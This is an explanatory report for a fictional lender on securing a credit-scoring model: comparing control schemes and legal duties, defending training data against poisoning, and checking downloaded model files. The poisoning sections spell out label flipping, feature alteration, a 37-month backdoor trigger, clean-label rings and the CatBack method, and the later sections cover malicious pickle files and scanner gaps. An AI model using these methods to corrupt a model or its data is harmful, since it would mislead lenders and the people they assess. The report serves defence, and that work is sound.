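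Under SI-03(08), which covers unauthorised commands, programs that take in data should check it for system commands. Web applications make a similar check for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. The check adds little to a prediction service that accepts 40 numbers and rejects everything else. It could help at the start of the pipeline, where brokers and loan officers type free text into the operational database.

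An assessor would find NIST's draft overlay hard to use for now. NIST leaves the wording of all 11 controls unchanged and adds only discussion, except for vulnerability scanning, where it also suggests when to scan. In much of the discussion, NIST tells organisations what to "consider". HITRUST sets a period, such as monthly or every six months, for many of its requirements, so an assessor can check whether the lender kept to it. With the overlay, the lender has to set most of those periods itself.

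The selection is also incomplete. NIST lists another 48 controls that it may include, including several that are important to the lender: component provenance, input validation, software integrity, penetration testing and differential privacy (adding calibrated noise so that results reveal little about any one person). None of the 11 drafted controls is mainly for checking the training data. NIST will presumably drop some of the 48 candidates, since they include automatic voltage controls for power equipment.

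NIST planned to publish a full draft for comment by the third quarter of the US fiscal year, which ended in June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, the project's page still had only the January outline. That day NIST changed the project's short name from COSAiS to COSIS, and the use case is now called "Using and Fine-Tuning Predictive SI". Earlier documents keep their old titles, so anyone looking for the draft should search under both names.

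### Five other schemes

Five more documents come up often when companies choose AI controls.

MITRE's SAFE-AI, by Kressel and colleagues, uses the same SP 800-53 catalogue as NIST's overlay but is already a finished report. Volunteers at OWASP, a software-security foundation, maintain the OWASP AI Exchange, a free online guide to attacks on AI and the controls against each. HITRUST drew on it for both its threats and its requirements. ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard that gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, was still a draft in 2025, so a lender should check its status before citing it in a contract.

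ETSI EN 304 223, from the European telecommunications standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI and grew out of a British government code of practice. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a large catalogue of controls for cloud-based AI services. The matrix comes with audit instructions for different kinds of company. Under the *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, for example, an auditor checks whether the planned audits cover training, validation, deployment and updates.

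| Scheme | How it groups controls | Written mainly for generative AI? | When the lender might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | SP 800-53 families, applied to the system's environment, platform, model and data | No | It already works with SP 800-53 |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Governance, limits on data and model behaviour, and controls against attacks during development, through use and on the running system | No | It needs a control for one particular attack |
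| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance organised by threat, such as poisoning, evasion and model theft | No | It already runs its security programme on ISO standards |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Thirteen principles, from design through development, deployment and maintenance to end of life | Partly: the focus is on deep neural networks, including generative AI | It is writing security terms into a supplier's contract |
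| AI Controls Matrix | Eighteen domains, most of them taken from ordinary cloud security, plus one for model security | Yes | It is assessing a cloud or model supplier |

A scheme written for generative AI can still help with access control, logging and supplier checks, which hardly depend on the type of model. Its model-specific controls have the same weakness as threat lists written for chatbots. ETSI's 13 principles focus on deep neural networks, which a lender using boosted trees does not have. Most of the principles would still make sense for that lender, but it should not promise compliance in a contract without agreeing what compliance means for its model.

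All these schemes overlap heavily, so adopting three of them would not triple the lender's security, and the lender would have to answer the same question about access rights in three formats.

### What the law requires

A private lender is not legally required to follow any of the schemes, but two sets of official rules may apply to its model whichever scheme it picks.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, security measures must address data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not those that detect financial fraud. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027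 at the latest for this kind of system, so a lender with customers in the EU should confirm which date is now law.

A HITRUST certificate would not prove compliance with the Act. HITRUST says its assessment touches on most of the Act's security obligations "to some degree", and it offers the certification as a complement to a compliance assessment. The clearest gap is accuracy, which the Act requires throughout the system's life. Drift is therefore a legal matter for the lender, even though it is not one of the 13 threats.

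Banks also have to consider guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from models that are wrong or misused. In the United States the main text has been SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. It calls for an inventory of models, validation by people who did not build them, and continued comparison of predictions with outcomes. It is not a regulation, but bank examiners have used it in their reviews. Regulators were reconsidering their approach in late 2025, so a bank should check for a newer text. In Britain the Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23 has set similar expectations since May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. A lender without a banking licence may fall outside both.

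The model-risk guidance is older than any of the AI security schemes and barely covers attackers. But it covers drift much better than they do, because it was written out of concern about models that lose money without anyone attacking them. A bank probably already has a team doing this work, and the security team should find out what that team measures before buying its own drift monitor.

### A rule for choosing

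The lender can test a scheme by going through its register and asking what each list would do about each entry. For the fictional lender, the answers look roughly like this, with drift added as a ninth row:

| Register entry | HITRUST | NIST's 11 drafted controls | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker misstates income | Input filtering | Little | A plausible lie passes the filter, so the lender still needs payslips |
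| Broker resubmits an applicant to find the limit | Limits on API calls, less precise scores, monthly monitoring | Real-time monitoring | A monthly check comes too late |
| Employee edits repayment labels | Restricted access, checks on training data, monthly monitoring of datasets | Least privilege, real-time monitoring | Loan officers need to edit these records for their work |
| Ring that pays for twelve months, then stops | Checks on training data | Quality metrics for training data | Every row is true when it enters the table |
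| Intruder with an engineer's password | Multi-factor log-in, monitoring of model files | Least privilege | Comparatively little |
| Supplier of a tampered library | Inspection, checks of hashes and signatures | Vulnerability scans | Tampering that no scanner yet recognises |
| Competitor who copies the model | Limits on API calls, less precise scores | Leak prevention and testing | Slow copying through several brokers' accounts |
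| Person who wants to know whether someone borrowed | Review of training data, less precise scores | Leak prevention and testing | Neither list sets an acceptable level of leakage |
| Drift | None | Periodic review against quality metrics | Comparing predictions with outcomes |

The second row shows why the lender should consult more than one list. A broker can submit the same applicant thirty times in an afternoon. If the lender checks only once a month, which is HITRUST's minimum, it might not find out until weeks after it has paid out the loan. Real-time monitoring would be better, and NIST's moderate baseline includes it. An organisation that has implemented the baseline already has the tool and only has to connect it to the prediction service.

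Timing also matters in catching the employee who edits labels. HITRUST's check for suspicious changes is monthly, and so is the lender's retraining. If the training job runs on the 1st and the check on the 15th, false labels can affect the live model for two weeks before anyone looks at them. The lender should run the check just before each training job, which neither list specifies.

A workable rule is to meet the legal requirements first, then adopt one scheme in full and borrow from the others only to fill gaps. The scheme to adopt in full is the one that somebody outside the company will check. If brokers or investors want a certificate, that is HITRUST. If the lender sells to federal agencies or already works with SP 800-53, it is SAFE-AI now and NIST's overlay once it is finished. If nobody outside the company is asking for a scheme, the OWASP AI Exchange is a suitable choice because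 it is free and covers predictive models properly.

The lender then checks each register entry, starting with those it rated high for likelihood or damage, to see whether the adopted controls would stop the attack or reveal it before the damage is done. If they wouldn't, the lender adds a control from another scheme or an ordinary one, such as asking for payslips. It can save money by leaving out controls that match no entry, unless the law or the certificate requires them. It should write down its reason for leaving out each control and reread that reason whenever the register changes.

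## Protecting the training data from poisoning

Two attackers in the lender's register poison the training table. One is an employee who edits repayment labels, and the other is a ring that makes its payments for twelve months and then stops. Both want the next monthly model to approve people it should refuse. The ring never enters a false value, so a check that exposes the employee can miss the ring completely. The lender needs to know which kind of poisoning a control works against before paying for it.

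### Four ways to poison a table

The loans and numbers in these examples are invented.

In *label flipping*, the attacker changes a row's outcome and leaves its features alone. Suppose 100 past borrowers had debts equal to 40–45% of their income, and 20 of them defaulted. A model that groups them together predicts a 20% risk of default for similar applicants. If an employee relabels 15 of the defaulters as having repaid, the predicted risk falls to 5%.

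The employee could get almost the same result by altering features and leaving every label correct. If he changes the recorded debts of those 15 defaulters from 42% to 60% of income, they move to a group where defaults are already common. That leaves 85 borrowers and 5 defaults in the original group, a risk of 6%. Comparing the labels with the bank's payment records would not reveal the change.

In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker plants training rows that share an unusual value, the trigger, and all have the same label. He later submits an input that contains the trigger. For example, fifty planted loans with a term of 37 months, all marked as repaid, could lead a decision tree to classify 37-month loans as safe, however much debt the applicant has. Hardly any honest customer asks for a 37-month loan, so the model seems to work normally until the attacker applies.

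The ring poisons the data with correctly labelled records, which researchers call clean-label poisoning. Suppose 200 genuine borrowers fit a profile and 20 of them (10%) defaulted. The ring takes out 100 small loans under the same profile and makes every payment for twelve months. The training data now contains 20 defaults in 300 loans, or 6.7%. If the lender refuses applicants whose predicted default rate is above 8%, the ring's next applications will pass, and it can ask for larger sums. The ring has to wait a year and pay interest, whereas the employee needs a few minutes at a keyboard.

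### How one false row changes a leaf

A lender has six past loans to borrowers whose debts were 20, 30, 38, 50, 55 and 60% of income. The first three repaid and the last three defaulted. A tree algorithm splits the loans at the threshold that best separates the outcomes, here 44%, halfway between 38 and 50%. An applicant with debts of 52% falls in the leaf above 44%, where every borrower defaulted, so the tree predicts default.

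Now someone adds a seventh loan, with debts of 52% and the label "repaid". The algorithm trains again:

1. It scores each threshold by Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of defaults in a group, and weights each group by its size. At 44% the lower group is pure and the upper group has three defaults in four loans, which gives 4/7 × 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.21. The next best threshold, 53.5%, gives 0.23, so the first split stays at 44%.
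2. The upper group now has mixed outcomes, so the algorithm splits it again, at 53.5%. The loans at 55% and 60% form a leaf that predicts default.
3. The loans at 50% and 52% still disagree, so it separates them at 51%.

The applicant with debts of 52% now falls in a leaf that covers 51% to 53.5% and contains only the false row, so the tree predicts repayment. Applicants outside that range get the same prediction as before.

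A rule that every leaf must hold at least three rows would have prevented the second and third splits. The upper leaf would contain three defaults in four loans, so the applicant's predicted risk would be 75% and the lender would still refuse. Even three false copies would lower the risk only to 50%. However, the rule also stops the tree from learning real patterns that few borrowers share.

Logistic regression fits the same 41 parameters to all the rows instead of fitting separate leaves, so one false row among thousands changes each parameter very little. It also can't learn every trigger. A tree can isolate 37-month loans by testing for terms above 36.5 and below 37.5 months, while a logistic regression with one weight for the term can only make the risk rise or fall steadily as the term gets longer. But if the lender's data scientists turn the term into separate yes-or-no columns, the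 37-month column gets its own weight and the model can learn the backdoor.

The ranking reverses when the errors are scattered at random. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) gave wrong labels to 5–20% of the training images in two collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. At 20%, logistic regression lost 7.1 percentage points of accuracy on the digits and 5.0 on the clothing. A random forest never lost more than 0.75 points. Each wrong label in a forest affects only a small neighbourhood, and the trees that didn't learn it usually outvote those that did. In logistic regression, all the errors add up in the same weights. This reasoning should also apply to loan tables, although they are very different from images. Even a forest that tolerates thousands of random labelling errors can still give a wrong answer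 because of one deliberately placed row.

### What one copied row does to five models

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tests whether a few planted rows can make a model mispredict one particular row, the target. The attacker knows the target's features, perhaps because it is his own application, and can overwrite rows in the table that supplies the model's labelled examples, but he knows nothing about the model. He replaces one to five randomly chosen rows with exact copies of the target that have the wrong label.

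Alparslan ran this on 30 public datasets with numeric features and a yes-or-no label, for 1,480 targets in all. Each model was given at most 2,400 labelled rows, and five copies never made up more than 1.2% of them. Two of the models, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5, were tabular foundation models. The other three were trained from scratch on the poisoned rows: a random forest, a logistic regression and CatBoost, a widely used version of gradient-boosted trees. The table gives the share of previously correct predictions that flipped, both averaged over the 30 datasets and for the "credit" dataset alone.

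| Model | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | Five copies | "Credit", one copy | "Credit", three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| TabPFN | 65% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 15% | 73% |
| TabICL | 53% | 79% | 94% | 99% | 3% | 90% |
| CatBoost | 52% | 80% | 93% | 99% | 20% | 85% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 3% | 5% | 9% | 3% | 3% |

To check that the false label caused the flips, Alparslan repeated every attack with copies that had the true label. Across all the datasets, models and numbers of copies, only one prediction flipped.

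The forest's result follows almost entirely from its default settings. Each of its 100 trees was trained on a random sample of rows, drawn with replacement, and grown until every leaf was pure. Such a sample has about a 63% chance of including any given row, so around 63 of the trees are trained on the false copy. In each of those trees, the target lands in the same leaf as its copy and gets the false label, which therefore wins the vote. The 16 targets that kept their correct prediction after one copy was added all had a genuine duplicate in the data with the true label.

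CatBoost builds 1,000 trees of depth six, and each adds a small correction. A tree of that depth has at most 64 leaves, so with 2,400 rows a leaf holds about 38 on average, and one false row has some influence. With the lender's 200,000 rows, a leaf would hold about 3,100 and an attacker would probably need many more copies, but Alparslan did not test tables of that size. A larger table would not protect a forest grown to pure leaves in this way.

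TabPFN predicts by a weighted vote of the labelled rows. When one mislabelled copy of the target row flipped the prediction, the copy had only 31% of the vote on average, but it also raised the share of genuine rows of the wrong class from 11% to 45%. In TabICL, the copy shifted the model's internal representation of the target towards the wrong class.

Logistic regression resisted the attack best, but its predictions were worse than the other models' when there was no attack. Alparslan measured quality by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Without an attack, logistic regression averaged 0.885, CatBoost 0.930 and the two foundation models about 0.96. Logistic regression was also much less resistant where one label was very rare. On a card-fraud dataset, five copies flipped 56% of its predictions. The training rows there included only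 about four real frauds, so five false ones could outnumber them.

These percentages apply only to the chosen datasets, not to company tables in general. Alparslan selected datasets on which both foundation models did well, drew targets equally from both classes where possible, left every model at its default settings and excluded categorical features. Alparslan also used exact copies as the poison because they are the easiest kind to find.

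Because a foundation model needs no training run, a false row in a live table affects the next prediction, and the attacker can delete it right after. Alparslan considers this attack easiest for someone who both records loan outcomes and submits an application. At the lender, that would be a loan officer who wants a loan. With monthly retraining, the officer would have to leave the false row in place until the training job had run.

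### Backdoors in tables with categories

Most company tables also contain categories, such as the purpose of a loan or the applicant's occupation. They make a backdoor harder to design, because nobody can add 0.3 to "plumber". Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, solved this by turning categories into numbers and back again:

1. The attacker replaces each category with r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1), where c is the number of rows with that category and c_max is the number with the most common one. If 600 of 1,000 loans are for cars, 300 for home repairs and 100 for weddings, the three purposes become 0, 0.50 and 0.83. Categories with equal counts get slightly different numbers.
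2. He trains a neural network on the converted table and searches for one set of changes that, when added to any row, pushes the prediction towards the label he wants. A penalty keeps the altered rows close to the most common values in each column, so that they don't stand out.
3. He applies the changes to a random 1–10% of the rows, rounds the results to real categories and gives those rows the label he wants.
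4. He converts everything back, so the victim receives a table that looks ordinary.

The changes are the same for every row, but the rows start at different values, so they end at different values. An analyst who searches for one suspicious value, such as 37 months, may find nothing.

Tajalli and colleagues tested three neural networks and XGBoost, another version of boosted trees, on five datasets. The search in the second step doesn't work on trees, so they designed the trigger on a neural network and then trained XGBoost on the poisoned table. With 1% of the rows poisoned, the trigger worked on XGBoost in about 99% of cases on census data, 94–95% on a bank's marketing data and nearly 100% on card-fraud data. With 10% poisoned, the rate on the marketing data rose above 99%. XGBoost's accuracy on normal rows of the marketing data was 84.7–84.9% with 1% poisoned, compared with 85.3% when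 trained on clean data.

An attacker hardly needs a method as refined as CatBack against boosted trees. Tajalli and colleagues also tried Badnets, an older attack that they adapted to tables by writing randomly chosen valid values into some of the numeric features. With 2% of the rows poisoned, Badnets worked on XGBoost slightly more often than CatBack did, on both the census and the marketing data. CatBack did better on the neural networks.

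Four defences that researchers had developed for neural networks did badly. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, and Beatrix, which looks for unusual patterns in the network's internal values, detected none of the attacks. Spectral Signatures, which looks for training rows that produce unusual internal values, missed more than 78% of them even in the settings that were worst for the attacker. Fine-Pruning, which removes little-used parts of the network, failed in more than 75% of cases. Boosted trees have no neurons to inspect or prune, so a lender that relies on them couldn't use most of these tools.

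The attacker in these experiments had access to the whole training table. For the lender, 1% of the table would be 2,000 loans, too many for one loan officer to alter by hand but easy for a supplier of training data or an engineer with a script. The attacker also has to make the same changes to his own application later, and a lender that asks for payslips limits which features he can change. The 37-month loan is more practical because applicants choose the term.

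### Why overall accuracy looks normal

In Alparslan's study, the AUC on all the other test rows changed by at most 0.001 on average, and by about 0.010 on the worst dataset. Khan and Abusaqer got a similar result with backdoors in images. Their random forest classified 94.75% of the digits correctly after clean training and 94.80% after training with a trigger in 5% of the images. The trigger worked every time.

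A check of overall accuracy can miss poisoning that favours one broker. Suppose a lender tests each new model on 20,000 loans. One broker arranged 200 of them, of which 20 defaulted, and last month's model correctly refused 12 of those 20. After an employee poisons the table in the broker's favour, the new model refuses none of them. Overall accuracy falls by 12 in 20,000, or 0.06 percentage points, and ordinary retraining could easily change it by more than that. The share of this broker's defaulters that the model catches has dropped from 60% to zero, but only someone who calculates the figure for each broker will see it.

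The result can be even more misleading if the test loans come from the same database as the training loans. An employee who relabels loans in both sets makes the poisoned model's wrong answers count as correct.

### Limiting who can write to the source tables

The first control is to reduce the number of people who can alter the data, which helps against label flipping, altered features and planted rows. HITRUST expects the organisation to approve each person's access to training data, withdraw it when the need ends and review all access periodically. The lender should apply this to the operational database as well as the monthly extract, because a false label in the database will be copied into the extract, however well the extract is guarded. Alparslan makes the same point about foundation models and adds the pipelines that assemble the labelled rows, since whoever controls a pipeline decides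 which rows the model is trained on.

Loan officers have to edit loan records, so the lender can't make the database read-only. It can still prevent them from editing the label by having the training job calculate "repaid" or "defaulted" from the payments the lender received. Where the label has to stay editable, the lender can require a second person to approve changes to old outcomes. This takes some staff time and delays legitimate corrections.

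An attacker can also exploit a predictable training schedule. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, describes "frontrunning" attacks on Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes copies of its data at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a copy is made, leaving little time for anyone to correct them. The lender's training job also runs on a known day, so an employee could change labels the evening before and restore them the next morning. One remedy in the guidance is to freeze edits long enough for someone to review them. The lender could do something similar by training only on values that someone has reviewed or that have not changed for two weeks.

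Access limits fail when an intruder uses a loan officer's password or when two employees collude. They also don't stop the ring, because it only needs the lender to approve its loans.

### Keeping a list of trusted sources

A trusted-source list stops poison that arrives in unvetted data, such as a broker's spreadsheet that a data scientist might add to get more examples of default. HITRUST requires the list to cover testing and validation data as well as training data. The list takes little work to maintain. For a foundation model, the lender should also list the tables from which the model reads labelled rows, even though the model isn't trained on them.

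HITRUST classes the list as a control that reduces variance, rather than one that prevents or detects attacks. This seems fair, because the lender's own loan database will be the first entry on the list, and that is where both the employee and the ring poison the data. A trusted supplier can also deliver a file that someone has tampered with, so downloaded data needs separate checks.

### Recording where each row came from

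HITRUST asks for the origin of each dataset, which helps little when a dataset contains 400 bad labels and 200,000 good ones. The NSA guidance recommends a signed, append-only record of every change. Whoever makes a change also signs it. Before each training run, the system checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the organisation stops the run and audits the data.

Such a record exposes anyone who changes the data without going through the application, such as an engineer who edits the database directly. It also makes an investigation much faster, because once the lender suspects an account, it can list every label that account changed and leave those rows out of the next training run. The record may also deter employees who know about it.

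With a live foundation model, an append-only record of changes to the table becomes close to essential. Alparslan recommends logging the rows behind each prediction, because an attacker can delete the false row afterwards. Storing 200,000 rows for every applicant would be impractical, but the lender can use the append-only record to reconstruct the table as it stood at any moment.

Signing values requires redesigning the database, managing signing keys and storing old values. The main weakness is that a signature proves who entered a value but not whether it is true, so a false label entered by an authorised loan officer still gets a valid signature.

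### Checking for duplicates and contradictory labels

A search for duplicates within the training table finds rows that a careless attacker has planted several times. It misses a row planted only once, as in Alparslan's experiments, because that row imitates an application that hasn't arrived yet. The lender therefore has to compare each new application with the training rows before it trusts the score. In Alparslan's experiments, this comparison found every planted copy but also raised false alarms for 2% of ordinary rows on average, almost all of them in a few datasets. The false alarm rate was 29% on mammography data with six features and practically zero on the "credit" dataset. With 40 columns in its table, the lender could expect few accidental matches.

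An attacker can get around the exact comparison by changing the copy's income by a dollar, and the copy will usually still fall into the same leaf as the target. The NSA guidance suggests fuzzy matching to catch near-duplicates, but ordinary borrowers resemble one another, so fuzzy matching would give the lender more false alarms to investigate.

Contradictory labels are a better clue to the employee's tampering. A loan marked "repaid" with no payments after the fourth month is stronger evidence than two nearly identical loans with opposite outcomes, since similar people sometimes fare differently. Comparing labels with payment records needs no machine learning, costs a lender very little and exposes flipped labels even when the flipped rows have no duplicates. It can't detect altered features or the ring's loans, and it works only where a second record exists. A hospital, for example, may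 have only the doctor's own notes to compare a diagnosis with.

### Sanitising the data before each run

Sanitisation means searching the training data for suspicious rows. HITRUST allows this to be done with statistics, manual inspection or automated tools, and the NSA guidance recommends doing it before every training run. It works against crude poisoning, such as impossible incomes or 300 loans from one branch all changed from "defaulted" to "repaid" on the same evening.

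Filtering out unusual rows also removes genuine ones. A filter that drops the most unusual 1% of the lender's table removes 2,000 loans, probably including those of many defaulters and self-employed borrowers, who matter most for training the model. Moving unusual rows to a separate table, where an analyst decides which to restore, would probably satisfy an assessor and do less harm than deleting them.

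Filters work best when their designers know the attack. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) built four filters against an attack that places mislabelled rows close to the average of the class it targets. One filter flags any row whose nearest neighbours are unusually close. On images of digits and everyday objects, two of the four found all the poisoned images with no false alarms, because this attack produces tight clusters. A single copied row forms no cluster, and the CatBack trigger includes a penalty for unusual values so that the poisoned rows pass an outlier test. The ring's loans look like good loans because they are good for twelve months.

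### Keeping a reference set out of reach

The test loans may be poisoned too, so the lender needs some loans whose outcomes it has verified independently. It stores them where nobody who edits the training table can change them, never trains on them, and scores them with each new model. Checking the results separately for each group of borrowers reveals poisoning that affects a whole group, whichever method the attacker used.

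Each group in the reference set must be large enough to distinguish poisoning from chance. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 past borrowers in a group defaulted, and an employee relabels 400 of those defaults as repaid. The model then predicts a risk of about 6%, although the true risk is 10%. If the reference set contains 500 loans from this group, the model will predict about 30 defaults and the lender will count about 50, a gap far too large to attribute to chance. With only 50 loans, the model would predict about 3 defaults and the lender would count about 5, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

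At ten minutes a loan, verifying 3,000 outcomes would take 500 hours. The verified set also goes out of date as the lender's customers change, so someone has to keep adding to it. It will miss any attack on rows unlike those it contains. A set with no 37-month loans won't reveal the 37-month backdoor, and the set will almost certainly miss a copied row that changes the prediction for a single application.

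### Training the model to resist

The last control is meant to limit the effect of the poisoned data that will still get through. HITRUST covers this in its requirement on additional training-data measures, which names adversarial training and randomised smoothing. The organisation must re-evaluate these measures after any security incident involving the AI system.

*Adversarial training* adds slightly altered copies of rows to the training data and keeps their original labels. For instance, the lender might copy a defaulted loan, lower the requested amount by $200 and keep the label "defaulted". This makes evasion harder, because small changes to an application then have less effect on the score. It is a poor defence against poisoning, because copies of a falsely labelled row carry the same false label and increase that row's influence.

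*Randomised smoothing* can help against a narrow false leaf. In the seven-loan example, the applicant with debts of 52% lands in a leaf that runs from 51% to 53.5%. If the lender scores this applicant many times, each time with a random change of up to five points in either direction, the values spread evenly over 47–57% and only a quarter fall into the false leaf. The other three quarters predict default, so the average does too. However, every score then takes hundreds of calculations, and real thresholds become blurred. Random changes also make little sense for a column such as the number of missed payments. An attacker can defeat the method by planting false rows across a wider band.

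The NSA guidance suggests combining several distinct models because poison may affect only some of them. But a random forest also combines many models, and one false row flipped 99% of its predictions, because each row is used to train about 63 of the 100 trees. To benefit, the lender has to train each model on different rows. It could divide its 200,000 loans into 50 separate parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote. One false row then affects only one model. If 40 of the 50 models would refuse an applicant, the attacker has to change at least 16 votes to get a majority for approval, which takes at least one false row in each of 16 parts.

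Each of those models would learn from 4,000 loans and about 200 defaults, so the lender should expect to lose some accuracy. The vote also gives no guarantee against the employee who relabels 400 loans, since each part would contain about eight of them. For the lender's boosted trees, increasing the minimum leaf size is an easier first step, because it requires changing only one setting and the data scientists can measure the loss of accuracy in an afternoon.

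## Checking downloaded models, data and libraries before use

Harmful material can also reach the lender through something it downloads or buys. Its training job already depends on open-source libraries, and it might also want to try a tabular foundation model from a public hub and add a credit bureau's data to its loan table. Most companies list their libraries, pin the versions and scan for known flaws. A saved model can be a program, but companies tend to treat the file as data, like a spreadsheet.

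### Why loading a model can run code

Data scientists usually save a scikit-learn model with pickle, a tool built into Python, or with joblib, which relies on pickle. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions import a function by name and call it with values from the file. A harmless model may need this to turn stored bytes back into an array. But whoever wrote the file chose the function, and it could be one that passes commands to the operating system. Such a command runs during loading, with all the permissions of the process that loads the file. At the lender, that process may be able to read the loan table.

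People can load a pickle without realising it. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) describes how MLflow, a tool for storing and tracking models, saved scikit-learn models in a pickle-based format by default. Anyone who could upload a model to a shared store could therefore run code on a colleague's machine when the colleague loaded it. In February 2026, HiddenLayer listed an unsafe-loading flaw in Flair, a text-processing library.

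The file format therefore matters for the lender's own models too. The intruder in its register who replaces the model file wants approvals for accomplices, but if the file is a pickle, he can also take over the prediction server.

### What safer formats allow and lose

scikit-learn's *Model persistence*, the library's official guidance, rates the ONNX format as the most secure option and skops as safer than pickle. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compare these with other libraries' formats in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*.

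| Format | What loading does | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| pickle, joblib, cloudpickle | Can run any code | Very little, which is why people keep using them |
| skops | Rebuilds objects of trusted types, and asks the user to approve the rest | Custom functions and some speed |
| ONNX | Rebuilds a calculation from a limited set of operations | The original Python object, and support for some models |
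| XGBoost's JSON or UBJSON | Reads the trees into XGBoost's own code | Some training settings |
| safetensors | Reads only the model's weights | The model's structure, which separate code has to supply |

If the lender builds its boosted trees with XGBoost, it should save them as JSON or UBJSON. XGBoost's documentation recommends pickle for people who need the training settings to continue training. The lender trains a new model every month, so it can keep those settings in a text file.

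skops includes a command that converts pickled scikit-learn models. Converting a pickle means loading it, so the lender should use the command only on files it made itself.

Model formats that avoid pickle can still be unsafe. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws, three in skops and three in the neural-network library Keras, and each let a crafted model run code. In one of the skops flaws, the security check and the loader read different parts of the file, so a user could approve a harmless-looking type while the loader called something else. In another, the skops tool for writing model cards silently switched to joblib if the file was not a real skops archive, so a user who was only trying to document a model could run code hidden in it. The maintainers had fixed all three skops flaws by version 0.13.0, so the lender should use that version or a later one.

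These formats also don't prevent a model from making predictions that an attacker has manipulated. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), a paper on language models, points out that safe formats and scanners address only code that runs when a model is loaded, not how the weights make it behave later. An XGBoost file with the 37-month backdoor would load without any warning.

### How common malicious files are

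Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, in March 2025. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found them in only 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The lower figure covers only new repositories, so the older files may still be there.

Far fewer files are malicious. Digregorio and colleagues cite a study that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring Hugging Face. They also report that by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models. Most of those 51,700 may be false alarms. In their sample, Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and 685 pickle files that had no valid scan result, and found nothing malicious. They did not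 inspect the other 8,838 files, which Hugging Face had labelled "safe" or "caution".

A well-known model from its maker's own account is therefore probably harmless. An obscure one may be riskier, but none of these counts measures how much riskier or gives a separate figure for tabular models.

### What scanners miss

A model scanner reads a file without loading it and looks for instructions that import risky functions. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

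| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only the files that each scanner could read. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has no misses in the table partly because it couldn't read seven of the malicious files. Their creators had packaged them in ways that machine-learning libraries can open but the three older scanners cannot.

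False alarms are common because harmless and malicious models can use the same functions. DITTO has a language model judge how a model file uses each function, which takes about four seconds per file. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model. When Qin and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly simple demonstrations that did no real damage. They also wrote two of the test attacks, so an independent test would be useful.

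A "Safe" label may mean only that no scanner supported the file's format. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two skops files that exploited flaws they had already made public. Hugging Face labelled both "Safe" because none of its four scanners supported skops. PickleScan also relied on file extensions. It flagged a malicious pickle named .pkl but reported the same file as "not a pickle" when its name ended in .skops. Hugging Face may have fixed this since 2025. The lender should still count a scan as passed only if the scanner supports the format and finished reading the file.

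### Six checks, in order

1. Record the origin: the publisher's account, the exact version, the download date and the licence. Without this, the lender doesn't know whose hash to compare.
2. Verify the hash or signature.
3. Scan the file with a tool that supports its format.
4. Load it in isolation, on a machine or in a container with no network connection, passwords or customer data, and watch for attempts to connect out or change other files. scikit-learn recommends a sandbox even for ONNX models. Code that waits for a certain date would get past this check.
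5. Read the publisher's model card.
6. Test the model on the lender's own data, in the same isolated place.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, the usual method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one label in a table of 200,000 loans produces a completely different hash. If the lender's hash matches the publisher's, the lender has the same file that the publisher hashed.

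A matching hash does not show that a file is safe. In the LiteLLM attack, the tampered versions would have matched their published hashes. A hash on the download page also offers little protection against an intruder who controls the page, because he can replace both the file and the hash.

A digital signature is harder to fake because the publisher creates it with a private key that need not be on the web server. It shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A valid signature does not show that the contents are true, and anyone who steals the key can produce one.

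### A foundation model from a public hub

Suppose the lender wants to test TabPFN, Prior Labs' tabular foundation model. The software comes from the Python Package Index (PyPI), and the weights come separately from Hugging Face on first use, so the lender has two downloads to check.

The PyPI page for Prior Labs' *TabPFN* gives SHA-256 hashes for version 10.2.0 and a signed record of where the files came from. PyPI verified that record in November 2026, but warns on the same page that it distributes packages and does not audit them. The package is about 1 MB and does not contain the model weights, so its hashes and signature don't cover them.

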